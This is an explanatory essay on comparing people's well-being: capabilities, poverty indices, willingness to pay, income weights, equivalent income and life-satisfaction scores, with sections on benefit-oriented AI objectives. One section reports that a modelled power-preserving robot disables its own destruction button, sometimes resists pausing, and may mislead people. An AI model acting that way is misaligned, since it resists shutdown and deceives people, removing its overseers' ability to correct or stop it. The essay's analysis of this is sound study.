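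Rawls argued in 1975 that hard cases of this kind can distract our moral judgement by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He adds that the problem goes well beyond hard cases, because people's needs also vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size, which affects how much food they need. He accuses Rawls of "fetishism", meaning that Rawls treats goods as advantage in themselves instead of looking at what they do for the person who has them.

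### Capabilities

Sen therefore proposes comparing capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough to eat, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. A functioning, in his terms, is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people who aren't eating, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food. Their functionings are alike, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat.

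Conversion factors are whatever helps or hinders a person in turning goods into functionings. Ratti and Graves divide them into personal factors, such as metabolism or the ability to read, social factors, such as customs that keep girls out of school, and environmental factors, such as climate. A bicycle greatly extends what someone in the Netherlands can do, because there are cycle paths, but it does little for someone in a desert. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs determine which goods count as necessities.

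Whether a person can climb stairs or read a ballot paper is the same kind of fact for everyone, so comparing capabilities avoids the puzzle of how one person's preferences relate to another's. But Sen acknowledges that an index of capabilities can serve different aims. An official could use it to help whoever has least or whoever would gain most. Carla can do less than Dev, but Dev would regain more years of being able to work and travel, so the official still has to decide whether to go by levels or units.

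### Weighing one capability against another

She also has to decide how much each capability counts. Suppose she records whether three people reach an adequate level in four respects.

| Person | Health | Schooling | Housing | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | lacks | has | lacks | has |
| Ivan | has | lacks | has | has |
| Joy | has | lacks | lacks | lacks |

The facts in the table aren't enough to tell whether Hana, who is ill and badly housed, is worse off than Ivan, who can't read. Economists call this the index problem, because an official who wants a single ranking needs an index that combines health, schooling and the rest. Sen called the problem serious in 1979, and noted that Rawls faces much the same one in combining income with opportunities and the bases of self-respect.

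The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the other main theorist of capabilities, sets a threshold for each capability instead of weighing them. She lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A just government must bring every citizen up to the threshold for all ten, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. On this view Hana, Ivan and Joy all have a valid complaint, and no weights are needed to establish that. Thresholds are less useful to an official who can help only one of them. Ratti and Graves also point out that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's thresholds are, and anyone who sets a high threshold for schooling and a low one for housing has in effect weighted them.

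Sen is willing to leave some pairs of people unranked, as he is when comparing utilities. Joy lacks everything that Ivan lacks and two things more, so she is worse off than he is whatever the weights. A little agreement about weights lets us rank more pairs. Suppose everyone accepts that each capability counts for less than twice as much as any other. Then schooling and political freedom together must outweigh health, so Joy is worse off than Hana. Health and housing together must outweigh schooling, so Hana is worse off than Ivan. This ranks all three without settling the exact weights. Partial rankings are most useful when people's situations differ greatly, but they can't rank someone who lacks only health against someone who lacks only schooling.

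The remaining answer is to choose the weights in public. Sen has never endorsed a fixed list of capabilities. In 1979 he thought that shared preferences would rank some combinations of capabilities, and that a society's established conventions of importance would have to settle others. He later put more emphasis on public discussion, which can expose bad reasons but may still leave citizens disagreeing. A council could ask each citizen to divide 100 points among the four capabilities and average the answers. This normalises citizens' judgements by a fixed rule, since everyone has the same number of points however strongly they feel. It is easier to justify than normalising preferences about a bus stop, because citizens are judging what matters for everyone rather than reporting their own stakes.

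### A poverty count

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that turns a table like this into a single figure, and the United Nations uses it in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The method has two cutoffs, one for what counts as lacking each item and one for how much a person must lack to count as poor. Person i's score is

cᵢ = w₁gᵢ₁ + w₂gᵢ₂ + w₃gᵢ₃ + w₄gᵢ₄,

where g is 1 if the person lacks the item and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. A person is poor if the score is at least k. The poverty figure is M₀ = H × A, where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average score among the poor.

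If each item has a weight of a quarter and k is one half, Hana scores 0.5, Ivan 0.25 and Joy 0.75. Hana and Joy count as poor, so H is two thirds, A is 0.625 and M₀ is about 0.42. If schooling instead has a weight of one half and the other items a sixth each, Hana's score falls to a third and Ivan's rises to a half. Ivan then counts as poor and Hana doesn't, although neither person's situation has changed.

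The cutoff k matters too. Suppose the official, using equal weights, can provide one missing item to one person. Giving Hana health care lowers her score to 0.25, so she is no longer counted as poor and M₀ falls by about 0.17. Giving Joy schooling lowers M₀ by only about 0.08, because she is still poor, and giving Ivan schooling changes nothing. An official trying to reduce M₀ as fast as possible would therefore help Hana before Joy, even though Joy is worse off. The method works better for tracking poverty in a country than for choosing whom to help. One advantage is that anyone can change the weights and the cutoff and see which conclusions still hold.

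### Whether an index brings the old problem back

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that using a list of objective goods instead of utility only replaces one hard problem with another. He asks what could justify applying the same index of those goods to two people with very different preferences and goals, and thinks any answer leads back towards the questions about comparing utilities that the list was meant to avoid.

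An example shows how hard his question is. Kim cares most about health and Lou about schooling, and both are scored out of 10. Kim would rather have 8 for health and 1 for schooling than 4 and 5. Lou would rather have 3 and 4 than 9 and 2. Suppose the index respects each person's priorities about their own life, and also counts anyone with more of both goods as better off than anyone with less of both. Then:

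- Kim with 4 and 5 is better off than Lou with 3 and 4, because Kim has more of both.
- Lou with 3 and 4 is better off than Lou with 9 and 2, because Lou prefers it.
- Lou with 9 and 2 is better off than Kim with 8 and 1, because Lou has more of both.
- Kim with 8 and 1 is better off than Kim with 4 and 5, because Kim prefers it.

The ranking is circular, much as Olga's and Neil's was. The index must either override someone's priorities or sometimes rank a person with more of everything as worse off.

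Defenders of a public index usually accept the first drawback. They can say that the index is for deciding what citizens owe one another, and that Kim may still live by her own priorities. The index also replaces a hidden quantity, the unit of someone's utility, with weights that everyone can see and dispute. That is a gain, but the weights express a moral judgement, as Robbins would have expected. Pivato himself allows that if one person scores much higher than another on every item of a comprehensive list, the first is plausibly better off. The example of Kim and Lou makes even this claim less secure when the gap is small.

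### Benefit as capability

Designers who want an AI system to benefit people have to decide what a benefit is, and London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, report that roughly half of the published frameworks for responsible AI don't mention benefit at all. Their own account uses capabilities. A person has resources x and personal characteristics c, and lives in a society with conditions s. By choosing a way f of using the resources, the person achieves a list of functionings

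b = f(x; s, c).

The person's freedom, Q, is the set of all the lists they could achieve. Their real freedom, Q*, is the set of lists in Q that meet a minimum level for every basic capability, such as Nussbaum's ten. The minimum can be lower for someone with a profound disability who couldn't reach the usual level.

London and Heidari then set two conditions that any acceptable use of an AI system must meet. First, if a person's real freedom includes any options, the system must leave at least one. Second, for every life that is among the best available by the person's own considered values, the system must leave at least one that is as good by those values. Suppose a daughter who cares most about safety installs a monitoring system in the home of her father, who cares most about privacy. The system may make him safer, but if it takes away the private life he values, it fails the second condition.

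They also separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A speaker that plays music on a spoken command is a small convenience for most people. A meal planner that lets someone with early cognitive decline keep living independently is a meaningful benefit, because it protects a basic capability or a life the person values.

This account uses two standards to handle differences between people. The minimum levels are the same for everyone with similar characteristics, while each person's own values determine what counts as a good life. London and Heidari don't put those values on one scale even within a single life, so some options remain unranked. The framework is also limited to assessing one person at a time. It can show that a system has harmed Hana, but not how much harm to her a gain for Ivan could justify. London and Heidari don't intend developers to automate their conditions, and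 they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries.

### Counting the goals people could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want an objective that an AI system could compute. They set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). They think London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of meaning and a list of basic capabilities that is hard to compile. Their system, which they call a robot, considers every goal a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to reach each one, without trying to learn what anyone wants.

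A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Hana is at the library. For each goal, C is the probability that the person reaches it, reduced for delay. The robot estimates C from a model of how the person would behave with that goal, including the person's mistakes and what others are likely to do. A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + ... + Cₙ²).

The exponent only has to be greater than 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options than to uncertain ones. Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such goals has 3 bits. If a person has four possible goals and a 50 percent chance of reaching each, the squared probabilities add up to 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

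Probabilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so the measure has no arbitrary unit like the one that made Ana and Ben incomparable. It also avoids both problems that led Sen and Rawls away from utility. The disabled man's score reflects his inability to get around, regardless of how cheerful he is, and nobody gets extra help for having a taste for champagne.

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

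P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + ...),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. They derive the formula from conditions that include treating everyone alike and preferring a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one. With ξ set at 1, each person adds to the sum the reciprocal of their effective number of options, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. Suppose Hana and Ivan each have two options, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away Hana's choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however many options Ivan gets. Gains to two other people could outweigh Hana's loss if each went from two options to more than four. With ξ at 2, it would take at least four others. Heitzig and Potham accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that each individual has some minimal rights.

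They treat time similarly, giving each moment a penalty of 2^(−ηP). The penalty falls more and more slowly as P rises, so a very good year can't easily make up for a very bad one. The robot adds up these penalties, giving later ones less weight, and averages the totals over the possible futures. In the general formula, it raises each future's total to a power ρ before averaging, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. The long-term score, L, is minus the logarithm of the average. The robot usually chooses actions with high scores but not always the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect the metric to miss some aspects of power.

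### What the robot would do

In small mathematical models, Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective. The robot offers people a limited number of options, because a person who makes mistakes does worse with too many. It commits in advance to responding to commands in predictable ways, since people can plan better if they know what it will do. It also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1 percent, C is about 0.89 when the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 when it asks once. Asking twice gives a slightly lower C than asking once.

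Other results are less reassuring. The robot usually lets people pause it, unless it expects to be paused too often or its help is worth too much to them. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham also argue informally that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour where false beliefs help them to coordinate. They aren't sure such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase human power overall. But the robot's estimate of human power may be wrong, and once it has disabled the button, people who notice the error can no longer use it to stop the robot.

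The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham also reports a simulation in which a robot and a person share a small grid, and a locked door keeps the person from some of the squares. Although the robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation had only one person, so it didn't test the part of the objective that weighs one person's power against another's.

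The formula for P also gives odd results when the population changes. Every person adds a positive amount to the sum, so the arrival of anyone with finite power lowers P, even if the newcomer has an excellent life and nobody else loses anything. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large settings are likely to raise problems of population ethics and the question of who counts as human. They also leave people's power over one another for later work, though it matters a great deal wherever some people can stop others from reaching their goals.

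The index problem also arises in choosing the list of goals. Suppose Mia can't leave her house but can choose among sixteen television programmes, while Noor has one programme but can go out. If the list counts each programme as a goal and going out as one more, Mia has 4 bits of power and Noor has 1, so the robot gives priority to Noor. If the list also counts each place Noor could visit as a separate goal, Noor can have more power than Mia, and the robot would then give priority to Mia. Heitzig and Potham name the choice of goals and the level of detail in the robot's model as possible sources of error. They suggest that a later version could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. That would stop television programmes from dominating Mia's score, but if Mia had given up hope of going out, the robot would assign little value to helping her leave the house.

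## Money and income equivalents as the measure

When public officials compare a quieter street with a shorter journey, they usually convert both into money rather than counting how many goals each person can reach. People already trade money against quiet, safety and travelling time when they choose a house or a job, so officials can study those choices instead of deciding how much each good should count.

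A person's willingness to pay for a change is the largest sum they would give up to get it. If y is the person's income and u their utility function, it is the amount V for which

u(y − V, with the change) = u(y, without the change).

V doesn't depend on the zero or unit chosen for u. If we divide all Ben's utilities by ten, both sides of the equation are divided by ten and V stays the same. For a change that makes someone worse off, the corresponding figure is the smallest sum they would accept as compensation.

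HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets out how British officials should weigh the costs and benefits of public spending. They start from market prices. Where there is no price, they try to infer one from behaviour, for example from how much more people pay for houses near a park, or how much time and money visitors spend to reach a free beauty spot. Only if there is no robust evidence from behaviour may they use surveys asking people what they would pay, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

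### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Suppose lorries now drive past Owen's house, and the council could send them past Tess's house instead. Owen's household lives on £60,000 a year and Tess's on £15,000. Each household would pay 2 percent of its income for a year without lorries, which is £1,200 for Owen and £300 for Tess. Suppose also that Tess would accept £300 to put up with them. Owen could pay her that and still be £900 better off, so moving the lorries passes the Kaldor-Hicks test of whether the winners could compensate the losers.

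If Owen paid Tess £400, say, both of them would prefer the move, and nobody would need to compare their welfare. But the test requires only that he could pay. If he keeps the money, Tess gets the lorries and nothing else, and the council can call this an improvement only by treating Owen's £1,200 as outweighing her £300. If their incomes had been reversed, Tess would have offered £1,200, and the test would have left the lorries in Owen's street. Greaves and Lederman argue that the test implicitly compares welfare by assuming that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, however rich they are, a hypothesis they call highly implausible.

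For a small change, a person's willingness to pay is roughly ΔU/λ, where ΔU is the change in their utility and λ is the utility they would get from one more pound. Adding up willingness to pay therefore means adding up people's changes in utility, each weighted by that person's 1/λ. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the Kaldor–Hicks test sets them so that a pound counts equally for everyone. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, λ is 1 divided by income, so each person's weight equals their income. Owen's utility then counts four times as much as Tess's because his income is four times hers.

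Defenders of the test reply that it measures only the size of the total, which governments can share out through taxes and benefits. This is a good reply when governments do so. Defenders also argue that people who lose from one decision will gain from the next, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over many decisions. That could be true if the losses fell at random. But Tess's low income lowers her willingness to pay every time, so the test will tend to favour Owen whenever the two want different things.

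The result can also depend on where the lorries start. Tess's income limits what she can pay but not what she would accept, and she might want £1,500 to put up with lorries that don't currently use her street. Moving them there would then fail the test. But if they already drove past her house, moving them to Owen's would also fail, because she could offer only £300 and he would want at least £1,200.

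### Weighting pounds by income

Officials can drop the assumption that a pound does everyone equal good and still use money. A distributional weight counts a pound for more when it goes to a poorer person:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^ε.

The formula follows from assuming that everyone's utility depends on income in the same way, and that a 1 percent rise in income reduces the value of an extra pound by about ε percent. If ε is 0, every pound counts the same, and if ε is 1, equal percentage changes in income count the same.

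HM Treasury uses the national median income as the reference and sets ε at 1.3. Officials first adjust each household's income for its size and make-up, since a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. Suppose the median is £30,000, and Tess's and Owen's incomes are already adjusted. Tess's weight is 2 to the power 1.3, or about 2.46, and Owen's is 0.5 to the power 1.3, or about 0.41. The table shows what each would pay to avoid the lorries, weighted using different powers.

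| Power ε | Tess's £300 counts as | Owen's £1,200 counts as | Street the lorries should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £300 | £1,200 | Owen's |
| 1 | £600 | £600 | tie |
| 1.25 | £714 | £505 | Tess's |
| 1.3 | £739 | £487 | Tess's |
| 1.4 | £792 | £455 | Tess's |
| 1.5 | £849 | £424 | Tess's |

The tie at a power of 1 comes from the assumption that each household would give up 2 percent of its income. Here the council only needs to know whether the true power is above or below 1.

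Weights also change how officials treat transfers. In an unweighted appraisal, moving £1,000 from Owen to Tess has no effect on the total. With a power of 1.3, it adds £2,462 for Tess and subtracts £406 for Owen, so a project that costs Owen £1,000 will pass if it gives Tess more than about £165. Critics say this lets wasteful projects through, because the government could help Tess more cheaply by taxing Owen and sending her the money. That is a strong objection if the government would do this. If it wouldn't, the choice is between the wasteful project and leaving Tess as she is. HM Treasury requires officials to present the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones, partly so that ministers can see how the weights affect the result.

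### Where the powers come from

HM Treasury says it based its estimate of 1.3 on a review of international evidence. Some of this evidence appears in its *Discounting* (2026), which explains why appraisals count future benefits for less than present ones. *Discounting* cites a 2008 estimate of 1.3 by Richard Layard and colleagues and a 2018 estimate of 1.5 by Ben Groom and David Maddison, who pooled the results of several techniques. Layard's team used surveys in which people rate their own happiness or satisfaction. Groom and Maddison also looked at how people save, how much they pay for insurance, and how steeply income tax rises.

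These techniques rest on different assumptions. Saving and insurance choices show how quickly extra pounds lose value for one person, so using them to compare Tess with Owen also requires assuming that the same curve holds for both. Tax rates show what past governments thought was a fair sacrifice, so they are a questionable basis for advising the next government on what is fair. Surveys can compare different people, as long as everyone uses the answer scale in the same way.

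The same question arises between generations, because one reason to count future benefits for less is that people will probably be richer by then. HM Treasury uses a power of 1 here, so a pound for people who will be twice as rich as we are counts as 50p, before any allowance for impatience or risk, compared with 41p for someone twice as rich as the average today. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommends a power of 1.25 for both comparisons and gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. The government has since cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York, 2026).

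Freeman and Groom describe the exponent of 1.3 in the welfare weights as a measure of aversion to inequality, whereas HM Treasury presents it as an estimate of how quickly money loses value as people get richer. Both readings lead to the same formula, but surveys and insurance data are mainly relevant to the second. Someone who thinks the poor should get priority even when the gains in wellbeing are equal would want a higher exponent than such data support.

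American officials used weights only briefly. The November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with a power of 1.4. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. That month the incoming administration rescinded it and restored the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but don't weight the sums.

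### What income weights miss

All these formulas give the same weight to everyone with the same income, so the disabled man in Sen's example gets no more weight than a neighbour who can walk. They also rely on Robbins's assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, which here covers both how much people get from money and how quickly extra money loses its value.

The Green Book's weights are even coarser, because officials calculate them from a group's median income. If Tess lives on a street where most households are as rich as Owen's, and the official treats the street as one group, each of her pounds counts as 41p.

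Income weights raise a different problem when applied to health. British officials use surveys of what people would pay to value a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life adjusted for the person's health. If they apply one figure to everybody, Tess's year counts the same as Owen's, although he could pay more for his. If they also multiplied that figure by the income weights, Tess's year would count about six times as much as Owen's. Few people who want to help the poor would go that far. HM Treasury discounts health at a lower rate than money because it holds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. If that is right, the weights should apply to money but not to years of life.

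### Equivalent income

Equivalent income takes health and other circumstances into account by asking each person what they are worth in money. It is the income that, together with reference conditions such as good health, a person would find exactly as good as their actual situation. If y is income and h is health, the equivalent income y* satisfies

u(y*, reference health) = u(y, h).

Priya and Leo each have an income of £30,000. Priya is healthy, so her equivalent income is also £30,000. Leo has painful arthritis and would be just as content with £18,000 and good health, so his equivalent income is £18,000. The £12,000 difference is his willingness to pay for good health.

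Willingness to pay measures the size of a change, so it can be used for unit comparisons. Equivalent income measures how well off people are, so it allows level comparisons. An official can say that Leo is worse off than Priya and use his equivalent income in the formula for distributional weights. With a power of 1.3, a pound for Leo then counts as about £1.94, while a pound for Priya counts as £1.

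The French economist Marc Fleurbaey, who helped develop this measure, defends it because it respects each person's own preferences. If Leo prefers one combination of income and health to another, his equivalent income is higher in the one he prefers. The weight given to his health depends on his preferences, not on a panel's judgement. The calculation needs only his ranking of situations, so it gives the same result for any utility function that represents his preferences. Fleurbaey contrasts this with asking people how satisfied they are, since someone with high standards may give a low score to a life he wouldn't exchange for his neighbour's.

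Temperament cancels out for the same reason. Suppose a person's satisfaction is c + 2 ln y, minus 1 if they are ill, where c is large for cheerful people and small for gloomy ones. An ill person's equivalent income solves

c + 2 ln y* = c + 2 ln y − 1,

so c drops out and y* is y multiplied by e^(−1/2), or about 0.61y. With £30,000, that is about £18,200 for the cheerful and the gloomy alike. So Sen's disabled man would count as worse off than his neighbour, however cheerful he is, as long as he would give up income to be able to get about. If he has stopped wanting to get about, he would give up nothing, and the measure would count him as no worse off. Equivalent income therefore deals with cheerfulness but not with preferences that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances.

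Equivalent income can also, oddly, rank someone as worse off than a person with less money and worse health. Marta has £28,000 and slightly worse arthritis than Leo, but she minds it much less and would be as content with £24,000 and good health as she is now. Leo has more money and better health than Marta, yet his equivalent income is £6,000 lower. As with Kim and Lou, this follows from respecting what each person cares about, and Fleurbaey accepts it. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own tastes may doubt that Leo's stronger feelings about health should give him a larger claim.

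### The choice of reference conditions

The most common objection is that the result depends on the reference conditions. Suppose Marta and Leo have the same income and the same arthritis. To be as content as they are now, Leo would need £18,000 in good health and Marta £27,000, so Leo is worse off. If the reference is severe arthritis instead, Leo, who dreads it, would need £55,000 and Marta only £35,000, so Marta is worse off, though neither person's income, health or preferences have changed.

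For health, Fleurbaey and others use good health as the reference. Priya is healthy, and how much she would hate to be ill doesn't seem to affect how well off she is. Good health is the only reference that gives this result, and it ranks healthy people by income alone. If the reference were severe arthritis, a healthy person who dreaded illness would count as richer than one who didn't, even if they had the same income.

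The answer is less convincing for other circumstances, such as working hours, which have no obvious normal level. If the reference is a short week, people who value free time tend to have low equivalent incomes, because they would give up a lot of money to work less, but if it is a very long week, they tend to have high ones. An official who chooses the reference therefore decides whose tastes give them a claim on others, as she would by choosing the weights in an index.

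Koen Decancq and Dirk Neumann used a German survey from 2010 to compare five measures of well-being: income, equivalent income, life satisfaction, an index of several goods, and a measure based on von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Fewer than 1 percent of the people in the survey were in the worst-off tenth on all five. Chance alone would put almost nobody there, so the measures overlap somewhat, but a programme for the worst-off tenth would reach quite different people depending on which measure it used.

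### Adding up money-metric utilities

Money-metric utility applies the same idea to prices. It is the income a household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. It is a valid utility function for each household, since a better situation always gets a higher number. Every household's number is in pounds, which makes adding them up tempting.

Caradonna and Raines quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1974 called this practice a "perversion" and wrote that "any such temptation should be resisted". Their example of the two taxes shows the problem, since the money sum favoured one tax and the sum in a common unit favoured the other.

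The three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of them on the first of two goods. Both goods now cost 1, but the reference prices are 2 for the first good and 1 for the second. At the reference prices, the richest household would need about 3.33 to be as well off as it is now on 2, because it spends most of its income on the good that costs more at those prices. The household that spends least on that good would need only 1.11 to be as well off as it is now on 1. The sum of these income equivalents therefore counts each pound the richest household loses as 1.67 and each pound this poorer household loses as 1.11, although nobody has argued for giving the rich household's pounds more weight.

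The same calculation gives different answers with other reference prices. The table shows the total loss from each tax under three sets of reference prices. The tax with the smaller loss is better.

| Reference prices of the first and second good | Loss from taxing the first good | Loss from taxing the second good | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.55 | 1.31 | on the second good |
| 1 and 1 (today's prices) | 1 | 1 | tie |
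| 1 and 2 | 1.21 | 1.44 | on the first good |

If the reference prices are today's prices, a lost pound counts the same for everyone, so two taxes that raise the same revenue do equal harm by this measure. An official who chooses different reference prices can make either tax appear more harmful.

Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because the households' numbers have no common unit. Their own scale, which counts percentages, gives the same result here as distributional weights with a power of 1, and taxing the first good is better under both. It is also better with a power of 1.3, where its loss is 0.59, against 0.86 for the alternative.

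The charge of incoherence may be too strong. An official could have moral reasons for choosing certain reference prices, and Caradonna and Raines allow that moral premises from outside the theory could support the sum. Their own unit also has to be chosen for moral reasons. The better objection is that the money-metric sum takes its weights from the reference prices, where few people would look for a judgement about how much the rich should count. Distributional weights make that judgement explicit.

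Samuelson's warning doesn't apply to every use of these measures. Someone can use equivalent incomes to find out who is worst off without adding them together, and Fleurbaey favours giving priority to people whose equivalent incomes are low.

### What a program would have to know

An AI system that makes decisions for several people needs different information for each measure, and its designers have to make different choices.

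| Measure | What the system must know about each person | What its designers must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | The most the person would pay for the change, or the least they would accept | Whether to ask about paying or accepting |
| Weighted willingness to pay | The same, and the income and make-up of the household | The power and the reference income |
| Equivalent income | Income, health and other circumstances, and how the person would trade income against them | The reference conditions |
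| Money-metric utility | Income, and what the person would buy at other prices | The reference prices |

Willingness to pay requires the least data, and an automated system could often infer it from what people buy or bid. But if the system sees only that Tess offers £300 and Owen £1,200, it can't tell whether Owen minds the lorries more or just has more money. Income data would help, though many people would object to giving it to a program that assigns hospital beds or plans lorry routes. Even accurate income data can mislead, because a student with rich parents may have almost no income, and a pensioner with a small income may own a large house.

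Equivalent income is the hardest to infer from behaviour, because nobody sells good health, so Leo's purchases don't show what he would pay for it. The system could ask him, but people find such questions difficult, and HM Treasury's doubts about surveys apply to their answers. It could instead predict his answer from people with similar incomes and illnesses. Leo and Marta would then probably get the same figure, and the measure would no longer follow each person's own preferences, which is what Fleurbaey values most in it.

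Even reliable answers would not settle who should get the kidney. The program could ask Carla and Dev what income would make a year in good health as good as a year of their present lives. Their answers would show which of them is worse off this year. But to compare the year or two Carla has left with Dev's fifteen years, the program would also need to know how each values a longer life, and its designers would have to choose a reference length of life.

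## Self-reported well-being and the intensity of feeling as the measure

The kidney program could ask Carla and Dev how they feel, instead of asking what income would make up for their illness. This appeals most to people who think welfare consists largely of feelings. If the intensity of a feeling is a quantity, as weight is, all we need is a unit that is the same for everyone.

### Counting noticeable steps

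In 1881, Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest change a person can notice. Ana can't taste one more grain of sugar in her tea, but she can taste a spoonful, and some amount in between gives her the smallest change in pleasure she can notice. Edgeworth assumed that this smallest change is the same amount of pleasure in everyone, which lets us compare people by counting units. If opening a window raises Ana's pleasure by three units and lowers Ben's by two, Ana gains more than Ben loses.

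In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for giving equal weight to everyone's steps, the smallest changes in well-being they can notice. He started from the modest principle that if at least half the people prefer one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first is better for society. Suppose a change takes Ana up one full step and Ben down by slightly less than a step. Ben notices nothing, so he has no preference, and the principle favours the change. It also favours a change that takes Ben up one step and Ana down by slightly less. A full step for either person therefore outweighs anything less than a full step for the other, so their steps must count equally.

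This is a moral argument, and someone can reject its premise by saying that a loss too small for Ben to notice is still a loss. The bigger difficulty is that people may differ in how many steps they can distinguish. Suppose Ana can distinguish 20 steps between misery and bliss, and Ben 200. If every step counts equally, moving Ben from misery to bliss counts ten times as much as doing the same for Ana. Edgeworth might have accepted this, since he thought some people have a greater capacity for happiness. But perhaps Ben only discriminates more finely, as a piano tuner hears smaller differences in pitch than other people without enjoying the music more.

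Ng can reply that a difference in pleasure a person doesn't notice doesn't change how their life feels, so nothing smaller than a step could matter to a hedonist. That explains why a step is the smallest amount that counts, but not why it is the same amount of pleasure in two people. Jevons's problem also remains, because if Ben felt everything ten times as intensely as Ana and could only notice changes ten times as large, they would both report the same number of steps.

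### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Governments rarely count steps. They ask people a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and take an answer from 0 to 10. British officials then use a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A policy's total is

WELLBYs = average change in points × number of people × number of years.

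HM Treasury's standard value for a WELLBY is £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the low figure is meant to be consistent with the official value of a quality-adjusted life year, while the high figure comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction. The guidance dates from 2021. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it, and she pointed to that guidance and to the February revision of the Green Book, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

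Suppose a council can spend £2.8 million on either home visits for 200 isolated pensioners or improvements to a park that 5,000 people use.

| | Home visits | Park |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 200 | 5,000 |
| Average gain in points | 1 | 0.03 |
| Years | 1 | 2 |
| WELLBYs | 200 | 300 |
| Value at £10,000 | £2.0 million | £3.0 million |
| Value at £13,000 | £2.6 million | £3.9 million |
| Value at £16,000 | £3.2 million | £4.8 million |

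The park ranks first at every price, because the same price multiplies both totals. The price does affect whether a project is worth its cost, and the home visits are worth theirs only at £16,000.

A WELLBY is worth the same whoever receives it, so Owen's income no longer gives him an advantage over Tess. If lorries would lower each household's satisfaction by the same amount, the two streets count equally. But the method also treats a pensioner's rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a park user's rise from 8 to 9. An official who wants to prioritise the pensioner has to add a separate weight.

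No one can report a gain of 0.03 on a scale of whole numbers, so an average gain of 0.03 could mean that three people in every hundred went up a point and the rest stayed where they were. The method works only if we can add those three points to the points that pensioners report, which requires a point to be the same size everywhere on the scale and for everyone.

### Relabelling the scale

Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates these two requirements. A reporting function is the way a person turns a feeling into a number. It has to be linear, so that each extra point stands for an equal increase in feeling, and it has to be the same for different people. (A disabled man who has stopped hoping to get about may give a high score even if both requirements hold, but that is a reason to doubt that satisfaction is what matters.)

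The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that which group has the higher average well-being can depend on how people's answers correspond to their feelings. Suppose ten people all answer 6, while in a second group five answer 3 and five answer 8. The first group has the higher average answer. But if the intensity of feeling is proportional to the square of the number, the second group has the higher average intensity.

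| Feeling behind an answer | First group's average | Second group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the answer | 6 | 5.5 |
| Proportional to its square | 36 | 36.5 |

Each person's answers stay in the same order under both versions, so we can't determine from the answers alone which version is right. Stretching the top of the scale raises the second group's average relative to the first's because its answers are more spread out. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, prove a general version of this result. Even if happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both groups, some relabelling will reverse the order of their averages unless the groups have exactly the same spread.

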